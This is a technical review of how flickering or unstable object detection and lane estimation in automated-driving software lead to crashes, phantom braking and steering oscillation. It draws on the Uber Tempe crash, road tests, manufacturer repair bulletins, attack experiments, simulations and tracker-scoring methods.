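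The company also ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version detected and correctly classified Herzberg 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also reported that the software predicted she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Stopping from that point takes an average deceleration of only about 2.6 m/s², so the claim that the car would have avoided her is credible if the rest of the company's account is true.

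However, the simulation may not have tested the repair to the tracking history, because the new software classified the pedestrian correctly and may never have had to carry her history through a change of label. Uber had also made other changes by then, and it chose a scene that its engineers knew well. Running the old, changing labels through the new prediction rules would have been a more informative test. The constant-velocity calculation above suggests that the new rules would have worked in that test too, provided the software gave her observed movement more weight than the goals of vehicles and bicycles.

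Keeping an object's history when its label changes does not help if the object disappears from the output. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, and dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the robotaxi dropped its track of her 2.0 seconds before impact, and that tracking and classification were intermittent until 0.3 seconds before. This resembles the Tempe crash, but the timeline alone does not show that steadier tracking would have prevented the impact.

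### Probable cause

The NTSB named as the probable cause not the software but the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

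The evidence against the operator is strong. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before, so she was looking down for the whole period in which she or the software could have made an ordinary stop. NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond. In its calculation, the driver brakes fully by about 2 seconds before impact. This is cautious, because the SUV was then still nearly 40 m away and could have stopped in about 22 m.

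But Uber had designed the system to depend on her. It had cut the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017, and it seldom checked the video from the cameras facing the driver's seat. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and such uneventful repetition can make people stop watching.

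The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The agency expected an experimental system to make such errors and criticised Uber for having so few safeguards to catch them. Flicker and the rules built around it explain why the car did not brake, but the crash also depended on the AEB being disabled and the operator not watching.

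The courts dealt only with the operator. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan et al., *What's my role?*, 2024), and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). By then Uber no longer had a self-driving unit, having announced its sale to the start-up Aurora in 2020 (BusinessLive, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

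## Oscillating steering from shifting lane and path estimates

In Tempe, Uber's software planned to steer around Elaine Herzberg and abandoned the plan within 0.3 seconds. Most unstable steering is milder. The wheel twitches, or the car drifts from one side of its lane to the other and back, which drivers call ping-ponging.

Steering can oscillate in two different ways. In path jitter, the system's estimate of the lane or of its own path jumps around, and the controller follows it. In loop oscillation, the estimate may be accurate, but the system's steering corrections are too strong given their delay, so the car repeatedly overshoots the lane centre. A driver may not be able to tell the two apart, but better perception fixes only path jitter.

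### How a jump in the path reaches the wheel

Pure pursuit, one of the steering methods in Autoware, shows the effect most simply. The controller picks a target point on the path at a look-ahead distance $L$ and measures its lateral offset $y$, which is how far it lies to the side of the line the car is pointing along. It then steers along the circular arc that leads to the point. The curvature of that arc, the inverse of its radius, is

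$$\kappa = \frac{2y}{L^2}$$

The sideways acceleration is the curvature multiplied by the square of the speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and the target point jumps sideways by 0.2 m, somewhat more than the width of a painted line. If the target is 30 m ahead, the jump adds 0.4 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. If it is 15 m ahead, the jump adds 1.6 m/s², as much as a bend with a radius of 560 m at that speed.

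If the look-ahead is a time $T$ instead of a distance, the acceleration is $2y/T^2$, which does not depend on speed. The two cases above correspond to look-aheads of one second and half a second.

A longer look-ahead therefore damps jitter, but less than the formula predicts. If the camera's error is angular, for instance because the car has pitched or turned slightly, the offset error grows with distance, so doubling the look-ahead only halves the resulting acceleration instead of quartering it. A longer look-ahead also makes the car start turning earlier and cut the inside of bends.

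How long the error lasts matters as much as its size. An acceleration of 0.4 m/s² lasting a tenth of a second moves the car sideways by 2 mm. For a car that weaves smoothly by a distance $A$ to each side, with period $P$, the peak acceleration is

$$a = \left(\frac{2\pi}{P}\right)^2 A$$

A car that weaves half a metre to each side every four seconds needs a peak lateral acceleration of 1.2 m/s². The same weave every second would need about 20 m/s², more than twice what tyres can deliver. Visible ping-ponging therefore requires either errors that last a second or more, such as following the wrong line, or a steering control loop that oscillates on its own. Flicker from one frame to the next can shake the wheel, but it can't cause visible ping-ponging by itself.

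### When the steering loop swings by itself

A lane-centring system repeatedly measures the car's position in the lane and steers to correct it. The camera, the network and the steering motor all take time, which delays each correction. If the delay is long enough, the car has already crossed the centre, and the correction pushes it further out on the other side.

Engineers calculate how much extra delay a loop can tolerate as

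$$\tau_{max} = \frac{\varphi_m}{\omega_c}$$

Here $\omega_c$ is the crossover frequency, at which the correction is the same size as the swing. The correction shrinks relative to the swing as the frequency rises. The phase margin $\varphi_m$ is how much further the correction could lag at the crossover frequency, as a fraction of a cycle, before it reinforced the swing instead of cancelling it. With a margin of 45° (0.785 radians) and a crossover of 0.5 Hz (3.14 radians a second), the loop tolerates 0.25 seconds of additional delay. Raising the gain, the strength of the correction for a given error, raises the crossover frequency. If the crossover reaches 1 Hz and the margin stays at 45°, the tolerable delay halves.

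Assuming that the car changes direction as soon as its wheels turn, pure pursuit has a phase margin of about 66° and can tolerate a delay of about 0.52 times the look-ahead time. That is 0.52 seconds for a one-second look-ahead and 0.26 seconds for a half-second one. If the camera and network took 0.1 seconds and the steering motor 0.15, they would use up nearly all of the 0.26. At the limit, the car would swing about once every 2.9 seconds with the longer look-ahead and every 1.4 seconds with the shorter, slow enough for a driver to see it weave. Real tyres take time to build up side force, so real cars tolerate less delay.

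A short look-ahead thus amplifies path jitter and leaves less room for delay. The delay also differs between cars. *openpilot*, which runs on many makes, now estimates the delay while driving, and its developers expect this to make steering more accurate on some cars, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.10*.

Steering can oscillate even when no perception is involved. In MathWorks' *Lateral Control Tutorial*, a simulated car follows a planned path through a lane change, and switching to a different steering controller reduces the oscillation in the steering command.

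The two faults can also combine. A steering loop close to instability amplifies disturbances near its natural frequency, so a lane estimate that wanders slightly every three seconds can make the car weave visibly. Engineers can't separate the faults using only a log of the lane's position relative to the car, because that position swings whenever the car does. They have to subtract the car's movement or have a person steer while the software runs without controlling the car. With a person steering, path jitter will still appear in the software's output, but loop oscillation will stop because the system's corrections no longer move the car.

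### Planners that switch between paths

The planner can also cause path jitter by alternating between two candidate paths with nearly equal scores. Suppose one path passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, and they are 3 m apart at a look-ahead of 15 m. At 10 m/s, each switch changes the sideways acceleration by 2.7 m/s².

Smoothing works well for a lane estimate that jitters around the correct position, but it is dangerous when the planned path switches between the two sides of an obstacle, because the average of the two paths leads into the obstacle. The planner has to choose a side and keep to it unless the scene changes.

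The momentum-aware planner that Song and colleagues built, called MomAD, uses the previous plan to do this. In its main version, it extends an existing camera-based planner, SparseDrive, and works as follows:

1. The network generates 18 candidate paths, six for each of the commands left, right and straight on. Each is a series of points half a second apart.
2. The software puts the candidates and the previous path into the same coordinates, to allow for the car's movement since then.
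3. It measures the Hausdorff distance between each candidate and the previous path. For every point on one path, it finds the nearest point on the other, and the largest of these gaps, checked in both directions, is the distance. It selects the candidate with the smallest.
4. The network combines its internal representation of that candidate with those from the previous step, generates a new set of candidates, and follows the one with the highest score.

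Because the planner chooses by score again in the last step, the previous path influences the choice but doesn't determine it. The planner can still swerve for a new hazard, but it can also still switch back and forth between paths.

To make the planner less sensitive to unstable detections, the researchers also added noise to its internal description of objects and lanes during training. This made little difference in their tests on turns. Using the previous plan alone reduced the average gap between successive plans from 0.79 to 0.65 m, noise training alone left it at 0.79 m, and the two together reduced it to 0.63 m. Using two previous steps instead of one gave slightly worse results.

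The consistency measure, Trajectory Prediction Consistency, compares two plans only over the seconds that both cover. A planner that never changed its path would score perfectly, so the measure is useful only alongside measures of accuracy and collisions. It also misses a path that flips and flips back between labelled frames, which are half a second apart in the nuScenes driving recordings used in the study.

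Most nuScenes driving is straight, so the researchers also picked out a set of turns, with 17 scenes and 680 samples. For closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car follows its plans, they used the 220 routes of Bench2Drive.

| Test | SparseDrive | With MomAD |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes, gap between plans, 3-second average | 0.57 m | 0.54 m |
| All scenes, collision rate, 3-second average | 0.08% | 0.09% |
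| Turns, gap between plans, 3-second average | 0.79 m | 0.63 m |
| Turns, gap between plans at 6 seconds | 2.90 m | 1.93 m |
| Turns, collision rate at 6 seconds | 2.57% | 2.31% |
| Closed loop, success rate | 16.71% | 18.11% |
| Closed loop, comfort score | 48.63 | 51.20 |

Consistency on turns improves greatly, but the safety results are much weaker. In their abstract, the researchers claim a 26% lower collision rate on turns, but the rate fell from 2.57% to 2.31%, which is 0.26 percentage points, or about 10%. If each sample counts once, that is about two samples out of 680. The closed-loop gain over SparseDrive is about three more successful routes out of 220.

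The abstract also reports that MomAD improves closed-loop success by up to 16.3% over VAD, an older planner that outputs a single path. The improvement is about 10% over a version of VAD with several candidate paths. The comfort score suggests smoother driving, but the closed-loop results include no direct measure of steering oscillation.

The later *ActWorld-JEPA* improves on MomAD's consistency, reducing the gap between plans by a further 0.15 m at four seconds but only 0.01 m at six. These figures come from recorded driving, where the car never follows the plan, so they don't measure the effect on steering. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) addresses this with closed-loop tests that measure steering jerk and curvature variation as well as collisions and route completion.

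Training that improves a planner's overall score can also make the problem worse. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trained a planner on many scored alternatives to the path that a human driver took. On a set of difficult scenes, the planner's overall score rose from 50.80 to 56.13. But on simulated continuations of those scenes, in which other traffic reacts, its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3. The training rewarded each path separately and did not discourage switching between paths, so the planner could score well and still be unstable, as a detector can score well on each frame and still flicker.

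The driver-assistance system openpilot uses a simple form of momentum. Since *openpilot 0.9.7*, its driving model has received its own previous predicted curvature as an input, which its developers found made steering smoother.

### Weaving on real roads

The clearest road case comes from tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. IIHS (2018) drove five cars with lane centring over each of three hills up to six times. As a car nears a crest, the hill hides the lane markings beyond it. A 2016 Tesla Model S swerved left and right until it found its place in the lane, jolting the test drivers, and stayed in its lane in only 5 of 18 runs. A Mercedes E-Class stayed in its lane without erratic movements in 15 of 18 runs, and a Tesla Model 3 did so in 17.

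Repeated runs make it fairly certain that losing sight of the markings triggered the swerving. Jumps in the lane estimate are a suspected cause, but Tesla published no log to confirm them. The Mercedes lost sight of the same markings and kept steering steadily, so whether a car weaves depends on what its software does until the markings reappear.

AAA, the US motoring association, found that erratic lane-keeping was common but seldom established why. For its *Active Driving Assistance* (2020), test drivers covered about 4,000 miles in five cars and noted 521 events. They classed 206 as erratic lane positioning, which includes weaving, ping-ponging and driving far off-centre. The log for one car, a BMW X7, has 11 entries describing bouncing or ping-ponging. In one, a lane marking disappeared at an exit, and the car "bounced back and forth a bit" before recovering. Three others were on curves,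 and the remaining seven have no explanation. The exit event is a good candidate for path jitter, but the rest could equally be loop oscillation.

AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), a later test of five newer cars in Los Angeles traffic, recorded inadequate lane centring once every 11.3 miles. These events ranged from driving off-centre to steering out of the lane towards other vehicles. AAA suggested that surrounding traffic may contribute to the problem by hiding the lane markings.

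The two cars that allow hands-free driving on mapped motorways had such an event every 22.9 miles, while the other three had one every 8.4 miles. A system can use a stored map to locate the lane when the camera can't detect it, so a map should reduce path jitter. But the cars also differed in make, sensors and steering, so the test can't show how much the map helped.

Kia's *Limitations of Lane Keeping Assist*, a section of an owner's manual, lists more than two lane markings and a lane that suddenly disappears as sources of trouble, but doesn't describe how the car behaves in either case. *OpenLKA Dataset* (2025), a study of lane-keeping systems, recommends changes to road design and pavement maintenance because of the systems' limits.

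A better-documented case involves false lane markings. In 2019, openpilot users reported cars leaving clearly marked lanes in bright daylight. The developers found that sunlight reflecting off the bonnet had been mistaken for a lane line in the training data, so the model had learned to predict a line down the middle of the lane. This was a perception fault, but it pulled cars out of their lanes instead of making them weave.

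The evidence on shadows concerns braking. In the IIHS tests, the Model 3 slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles, seven of them at tree shadows. Tesla began removing radar three years later, so the removal can't explain those slowdowns.

### What manufacturers found

Carmakers have published causes of weaving in the repair instructions they send to dealers. The causes in the table come from General Motors' *Steering Wheel Oscillation while in Super Cruise Mode* (2025) and *Supercruise* (2025), Ford's *2024 F-150* (2024) and BMW's *Impaired Availability of Steering and Lane Control or Parking Manouver* (2023). Super Cruise is General Motors' hands-free system.

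| Vehicles | Behaviour | Stated cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Traverse, GMC Acadia, Buick Enclave | Oscillating wheel, wandering in the lane | Possibly an "over-boosted" lane-keeping response | New power steering software |
| Chevrolet Silverado EV, GMC Sierra EV | "Ping ponging" | "Anomaly in the lateral control calibration" | Vehicle-wide update, new image-processing software |
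| Ford F-150 | Slight movement of the wheel, drifting left and right | Possibly power steering software | New power steering software |
| BMW X3, X4, 5 Series and others | Movement from side to side within the markings | "Adaptation value deviation due to environmental influences" | Software update, radar recalibration |

The General Motors and Ford explanations mostly point to loop oscillation. An "over-boosted" response is one with too much gain. A later version of Ford's *2024 F-150* (2024) supports this by limiting the problem to trucks with a towing package or a particular hybrid engine. Either option could change how the truck responds to steering, but neither should change how it detects lane lines. BMW's wording is too vague to classify.

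A successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis, because weaker steering corrections also transmit less jitter from the path estimate to the steering. Perception may also have contributed in the electric pickups, since General Motors included new image-processing software in the repair, though it didn't explain what the software changed.

Openpilot users have reported similar oscillation. Lightrun's *Toyota* reproduces a 2022 report of prolonged oscillation in a 2017 Corolla at 20 to 35 mph, and describes it as common in that model. A 2024 entry in GitHub's *Issues*, a list of openpilot faults, describes an Ioniq 6 whose wheel oscillated at higher speeds, and is labeled "vehicle-specific". Because openpilot uses the same driving model in many cars, a fault confined to one car more likely comes from its steering response or delay than from the lane estimate, though neither entry includes a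 diagnosis to confirm this.

### Why the official record is thinner than for braking

*Lane Departure Recalls*, a website's summary of NHTSA data, counts only 11 lane departure recalls up to March 2026. They cover about 26,500 vehicles, and some may not involve weaving. The Tesla braking inquiry alone covered about 26 times as many vehicles, and NHTSA found that the slowdowns in that inquiry did not move cars within their lanes. Recalls for braking faults can also have stronger evidence of harm. Consumer Reports describes a 2026 Hyundai recall over camera software that could brake unexpectedly, with reports of four rear-end crashes and four injuries.

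One recent recall does concern steering by an automated driving system. Software from the robotaxi company Avride could make a vehicle change lanes, merge or "veer left or right" without yielding, and the recall affected 223 systems (NHTSA, 2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (NHTSA, 2026) says the remedy included limits on sideways manoeuvres and checks for conflicting traffic before a lane change. The fault therefore seems to have been in deciding when to move over, and there is no sign of repeated weaving.

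One likely reason there are few records of weaving is that drivers tolerate it more easily than sudden braking. A driver with both hands on the wheel can correct a drift almost without noticing, but sudden braking is hard to miss. If the car leaves its lane and crashes, investigators may conclude that the driver wasn't steering. Weaving also has no obvious start, so it is harder to log and count than a hard stop.

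Manufacturers may treat oscillating steering as a comfort problem to fix through a dealer update or in the next version. Consumer Reports found that Hyundai's second-generation system kept the car near the centre of the lane much better than the first, which tended to drift from side to side.

Many systems also switch off when they lose the lane, so the driver loses steering assistance instead of feeling the car weave. In the IIHS hill tests, the BMW 5 Series disengaged in 7 of 14 valid runs.

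## Experiments that measure how unstable detections reach the vehicle's controls

In the road cases, investigators usually have to infer why a car braked or weaved without its log. In an experiment, researchers can create a false, missing or flickering detection and record what follows. Many studies measure only the detector's output, and most of the studies below that also measure the effect on braking do so in simulation.

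### A Tesla that braked for a picture

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed two commercial driver-assistance systems images of things that weren't there. On a closed road, a Tesla Model X with cruise control set to 18 mph approached a projected image of a pedestrian and slowed to 14 mph by itself. In another test, the car was driving on Autopilot and stopped in the road after a screen ahead showed a stop sign for half a second during an advertisement. The other system, a Mobileye 630, which only warns the driver, gave false warnings.

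The Tesla results were measured on a real moving vehicle, which is rare in this field. The Model X had a forward radar, which could not have detected a solid object where the pedestrian appeared to stand, so the test counts against the idea that radar alone would have prevented phantom braking. A system that braked only when the radar also detected an object would miss some real pedestrians, because they reflect radar weakly.

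In the stop-sign test, the response lasted much longer than the detection, probably because the car has to store signs it has detected. A real stop sign leaves the camera's view before the car reaches the line. Storing the sign lets the car stop for a real one even if detection flickers, but it also makes the car come to a full stop after half a second of false detection. The researchers also parked the car in front of a screen and varied how long the signs appeared. The car recognised every sign shown for longer than about 0.4 seconds.

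The picture was really there, so these tests did not involve flicker in the strict sense. They show that a brief false detection was enough to stop the car, but not how often the car's software produced one on its own. They were run at low speed on one Tesla model with hardware and software from 2020, and Tesla has since removed radar and rewritten much of its perception software.

The researchers' defence, GhostBusters, uses four small neural networks to judge whether an object's light, surface, surroundings and apparent depth look real. In a test on 5,108 images, it caught 99.4% of the fake signs and rejected no real ones. If half the images showed real signs, a system that wrongly rejects 0.1% of real signs could still have rejected none in this test. At that rate, a car that passes 100 signs a day would ignore a real one about every ten days. Other defences followed, including PhaDe and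 DeGhost in 2024.

### Flashing lights and detector confidence

Members of the same group later studied a cause of flicker that occurs on ordinary roads. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a stationary car with its emergency lights off and then on, using the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, another manufacturer's car and five add-on driver aids, and ran four open-source detectors on the recordings.

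In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, it repeatedly fell below 0.4 in three of the four detectors. In a recording from one of the add-on cameras, confidence rose and fell 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lights measured the same frequency. This match is good evidence that the lights caused the changes in confidence.

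The size of the effect varied a lot, and it was worst in the dark. In one series of recordings, one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness, which would still pass a threshold of 0.5. With one set of lights, the same detector found the car in 90% of frames even at a threshold of 0.9. With another set, a fifth of its scores fell below 0.4.

Three common trackers did not fill the gaps in detection. At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle lasts 0.77 seconds, so if detection confidence stays low for half the cycle, the car goes undetected for about 0.4 seconds at a time. Trackers of this kind usually keep a lost object in memory without reporting it. A driving system that reported the object's predicted position instead would fill many of these gaps.

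The researchers took measurements only as far as the tracker and did not test whether a car would brake. They used Tesla's camera but not its detector. They acknowledge that their findings may not explain the crashes, so flicker remains a suspected cause. NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights, but it did not give a cause.

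The Caracetamol defence runs two detectors on each frame. The original detector processes the untouched image, while a copy retrained on night scenes with added flashing lights processes a version from which another network has removed the glare. For YOLOv3, glare removal and retraining raised average confidence from 0.50 to 0.71 and narrowed the gap between the lowest and highest values from 0.69 to 0.23. For SSD, the average rose only from 0.49 to 0.56, and the gap widened slightly. Existing glare-removal methods did not help much. With the best of them, Faster R-CNN had an average confidence of 0.59, compared with 0.63 without treatment.

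These tests measured confidence only for cars that were there. Caracetamol combines the detections of both networks, so it may also keep the false detections of both. A method meant to reduce missed emergency vehicles could therefore cause more phantom braking. The researchers also timed glare removal with only one detector, at 26 milliseconds a frame on one graphics card, although the full design runs two detectors.

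### Errors that vanish before the brakes

*SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in driving systems, reports that fooling a detector up to 98% of the time may still not change the tracker's result. Only 25.4% of the studies it covers, and 7.4% of those on camera-based object detection, tested a whole driving system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reviewed earlier research on hiding objects such as stop signs from detectors. All of that research counted missed detections, but none of it checked whether a complete driving system would have behaved differently.

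So many errors can disappear because a tracker can keep a track through missed frames. Suppose it drops an existing track only after 60 missed frames in a row, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. If the detector misses the object in 90% of frames at random, the chance that it misses the object in all 60 frames of a given stretch is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. If it misses 98%, the chance is about 30%.

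Real misses are seldom random, though. Flashing lights, a hidden lane marking or a truck in the way can cause many misses in a row, which are harder for a tracker to bridge. A detector's miss rate is therefore of little use for predicting braking unless the length of the gaps is also known.

### Errors that grow on the way

Other researchers alter the detector's output directly in a simulation, so they know exactly which error the controls received. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) did this in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*. Their simulated car had a lidar, a neural-network detector, a simple tracker and two controllers. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) braked when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and adaptive cruise control (ACC) kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. They ran six traffic scenarios 120 times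 each without errors, then repeated them with errors.

| Injected error | Effect on the simulated car |
|---|---|
| Car ahead missing for more than 0.4 s, highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs, braking 0.6 s late on average |
| False obstacle, highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20%, highway | Braking 0.5 s late on average |
| Distance underestimated, stop-and-go traffic | 46.2% more emergency braking |
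| Object present and absent in alternate frames | Oscillating braking in 52.4% of runs, 2.7 times the average jerk |

In two of these results, small perception errors had larger effects on the vehicle's motion. In 72.6% of the cases where the false obstacle triggered emergency braking, it had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The controller committed to braking as soon as the hazard appeared, so the braking could continue after the false obstacle disappeared. With alternating detections, acceleration swung repeatedly between positive and negative by more than 2.0 m/s² within 1.5 seconds, probably because the ACC speeds up when the road seems empty and slows when the car ahead reappears. This oscillation was most common when another car cut in, occurring in 61.2% of those runs.

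Ganiuly and colleagues reduced false emergency braking by 63.7% by requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car braked. They do not report how much later the car braked for real obstacles under this rule. When they limited how fast the brake command could change, the oscillation stopped in 78.5% of the affected runs. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced collisions with a vanishing car from 27.3% to 9.4%, but trips took 6.8% longer.

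The percentages are best treated as approximate because some of the figures conflict. In the runs without errors, the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds, yet automatic emergency braking, which had a threshold of 1.2 seconds, activated in 6.1% of them. Deceleration in those runs reportedly never exceeded 6.0 m/s², but it exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of cases in a later comparison.

The simulated brakes also seem slow. Jerk in the normal runs stayed below 3.1 m/s³, and at that rate braking of 6 m/s² takes nearly two seconds to build up, longer than the 1.2 seconds the AEB allows. A real car's emergency braking builds faster, which would make a false activation more abrupt. But real brakes also take time to build and release pressure, which would smooth out commands that alternate every frame. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number.

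### Which errors cause collisions at a junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five cars travelling at up to 54 km/h. Of the 18,356 runs, 9,661 included one of six kinds of perception error. Five kinds significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed cars, false cars, a blind region, a rotated view, and a delay of about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds.

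The sixth, a distance error of up to 100%, brought cars closer together but did not significantly increase collisions, probably because of how the researchers defined the error. They multiplied every crossing car's distance to the junction by the same fixed factor throughout a run. If the controller calculated speed from successive positions, its speed estimates were wrong by that factor too, and the errors cancelled when it divided distance by speed to predict each car's arrival time. They would not have cancelled if the distance error had changed from frame to frame.

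In half of the design's settings, the errors were intermittent, meaning that the software chose at random in each cycle whether to apply the error. Cycles averaged 14.5 milliseconds. Even at the highest probability, 50%, an error lasted only two cycles on average, or 29 milliseconds, which is less than one frame from a 30 Hz camera. A real detector that misses a car loses it for at least a whole frame, so these errors were shorter than most real flicker.

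The study also fed the controller altered data from the simulator instead of running a detector, so it can't show how often a real detector makes each error. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) addressed that problem by building statistical models of perception errors from real data, using the driving software Apollo and the nuScenes recordings, and injecting those errors into a simulator. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some models of this type start from objects that are actually present. They can remove or move a car but can't easily add one that isn't there, which limits their use for studying phantom braking.

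*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which Apollo detected a nonexistent object directly in front of the car, without anyone injecting the error, and decided to brake. In another run, the car hit a pedestrian half a second after detecting them, when even full braking could have cut its speed by no more than about 16 km/h. These are single events that the researchers examined by hand, and the computer-generated scenes may confuse a detector more than real roads do.

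### What a stability score measures

If unstable detections can disturb the brakes, a developer would like to measure the instability before putting a detector in a car. The Stability Index from Wang and colleagues compares two detections of the same object half a second apart, after subtracting the object's real movement:

$$SI = SI_c \times \frac{SI_l + SI_e + SI_h}{3}$$

The subscripts stand for confidence, location, extent (size) and heading. Each of the last three terms is the overlap between two boxes that differ only in that property, divided by the total space they occupy, so a perfectly steady detection scores 1. If the detector finds no match for the object in either frame, the pair scores zero.

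Suppose the box around a car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide jumps forward by 0.5 m and nothing else changes. The location term is 4.0 / 5.0 = 0.8, and the index is 0.93. If the box jumps sideways by 0.5 m instead, the index is 0.86. The forward jump therefore scores as milder, even though it is the one that distorts the closing speed to a car ahead, and so the time to collision.

The index compares scans half a second apart. The Waymo recordings have ten scans a second, so each scan is paired with the fifth one after it. Ten missed scans scattered through a recording usually spoil 20 pairs, while a single gap of ten scans spoils only 15. A car that disappears for a full second therefore scores better than one missed in ten separate scans, although the simulations above suggest that the long gap is more dangerous.

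Accuracy and stability have a correlation of about 0.83 for vehicles, about 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.85 for cyclists, which weakens the claim by Wang and colleagues that accuracy does not predict stability. Much of the scatter for vehicles comes from TransFusion, the only one of the eleven detectors that also uses camera images. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.96. The stability index also has a correlation of about 0.95 with a standard tracking score across the ten detectors that Wang and colleagues list, although they see no clear correlation.

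In one experiment, researchers retrained a detector, CenterPoint, with a penalty for making different errors on the same object in two versions of a scene. Its stability score for vehicles rose from 80.5 to 85.4, and its accuracy rose from 73.7 to 75.6. It was then slightly more stable than DSVT, which scored 84.9, but still about three points less accurate. When the two versions came from scans further apart in time, CenterPoint's stability rose slightly to 86.0, while its accuracy fell to 74.5. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide to stability among detectors trained in the usual way, but a poor one once developers train for stability directly.

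There is much less evidence that either score predicts how a vehicle drives. Piazzoni and colleagues report that the usual accuracy scores showed limitations in simulated drives with camera, lidar and combined sensors. Wang and colleagues did not connect their detectors to a planner or a car, so it is unknown whether a five-point gain on the index would prevent any needless braking. Running the same eleven detectors in one simulated car and counting its false slowdowns would test this directly.

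## Software designs that damp unstable perception

Wang and colleagues showed with CenterPoint that training can make a detector steadier, but some flicker always remains. The software after the detector has to decide which changes in its output the car should act on. The designs below are ordered from the tracker to the planner, followed by the monitors that check both. Most of these designs wait for more evidence or keep an earlier result for longer, so they can also slow the car's response to a real hazard.

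### Adding up the evidence that an object exists

The simplest rule counts detections. Under a "3 of 5" rule, the tracker confirms a new track and reports it to the rest of the system once the detector has found the object in three of the last five frames. This stops a false detection that lasts one or two frames, but not one that comes and goes. In the example in MathWorks' *Introduction to Track Logic*, an object that appears in every other frame passes the rule on the fifth frame.

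Larsen, Rolfsjord and colleagues (2023), in *BASE*, object that counting ignores how consistent the detections were and how confident the detector was. Their tracker belongs to an older family, common in radar and sonar, that keeps a running score for each track. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the object is real, so 0 means even odds and 6 means about 400 to 1. In its basic form, the update for each frame is

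$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{P_D}{P_{FA}} & \text{if the detector reports the object} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-P_D}{1-P_{FA}} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $P_D$ is the chance that the detector reports a real object in a given frame, and $P_{FA}$ is the chance that it reports one where there is nothing. With a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, each detection adds 2.2 and each miss subtracts 2.2. Suppose the tracker starts at even odds and confirms a track at 6:

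| Pattern | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected in every other frame | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Detected in every frame | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6, confirmed | | |
| One miss in the third frame | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6, confirmed |

The alternating detection never gets past 2.2, however long it lasts. Three detections in a row are enough. A single miss adds two frames, because the next detection only cancels it out.

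The protection against alternating detections depends on the rates the developer assumes. MathWorks' scoring example assumes a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Each detection then adds about 11 and each miss subtracts only 2.3, so an alternating detection passes the threshold of 25 on the fifth frame, no later than under the counting rule. A single false-alarm rate for the whole image is also too crude, because false detections are denser in the distance, where objects look small. Larsen and colleagues therefore learn from training data how false detections are spread over the image.

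The score can also include the detector's confidence. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) does this with calibrated confidence, adjusted so that, for example, detections with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. If a track starts at even odds, a detection with a calibrated confidence of 0.95 adds 2.9 to the score and one of 0.55 adds only 0.2. A shadow detected with a confidence of 0.55 in every frame would need 30 frames to reach a score of 6.

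A tracker also needs a rule for dropping tracks. After 100 detections that each add 2.2 to its score, a track would have a score of 220 and need about 100 misses to get back to zero. MathWorks' example avoids this by deleting a track once its score falls more than 5 below its highest value, which takes three misses in a row. Deleting a real object too soon is dangerous. In the highway simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, the controller treated a car ahead as a new object if it came back after being missing for more than 0.4 seconds, and the lowest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds.

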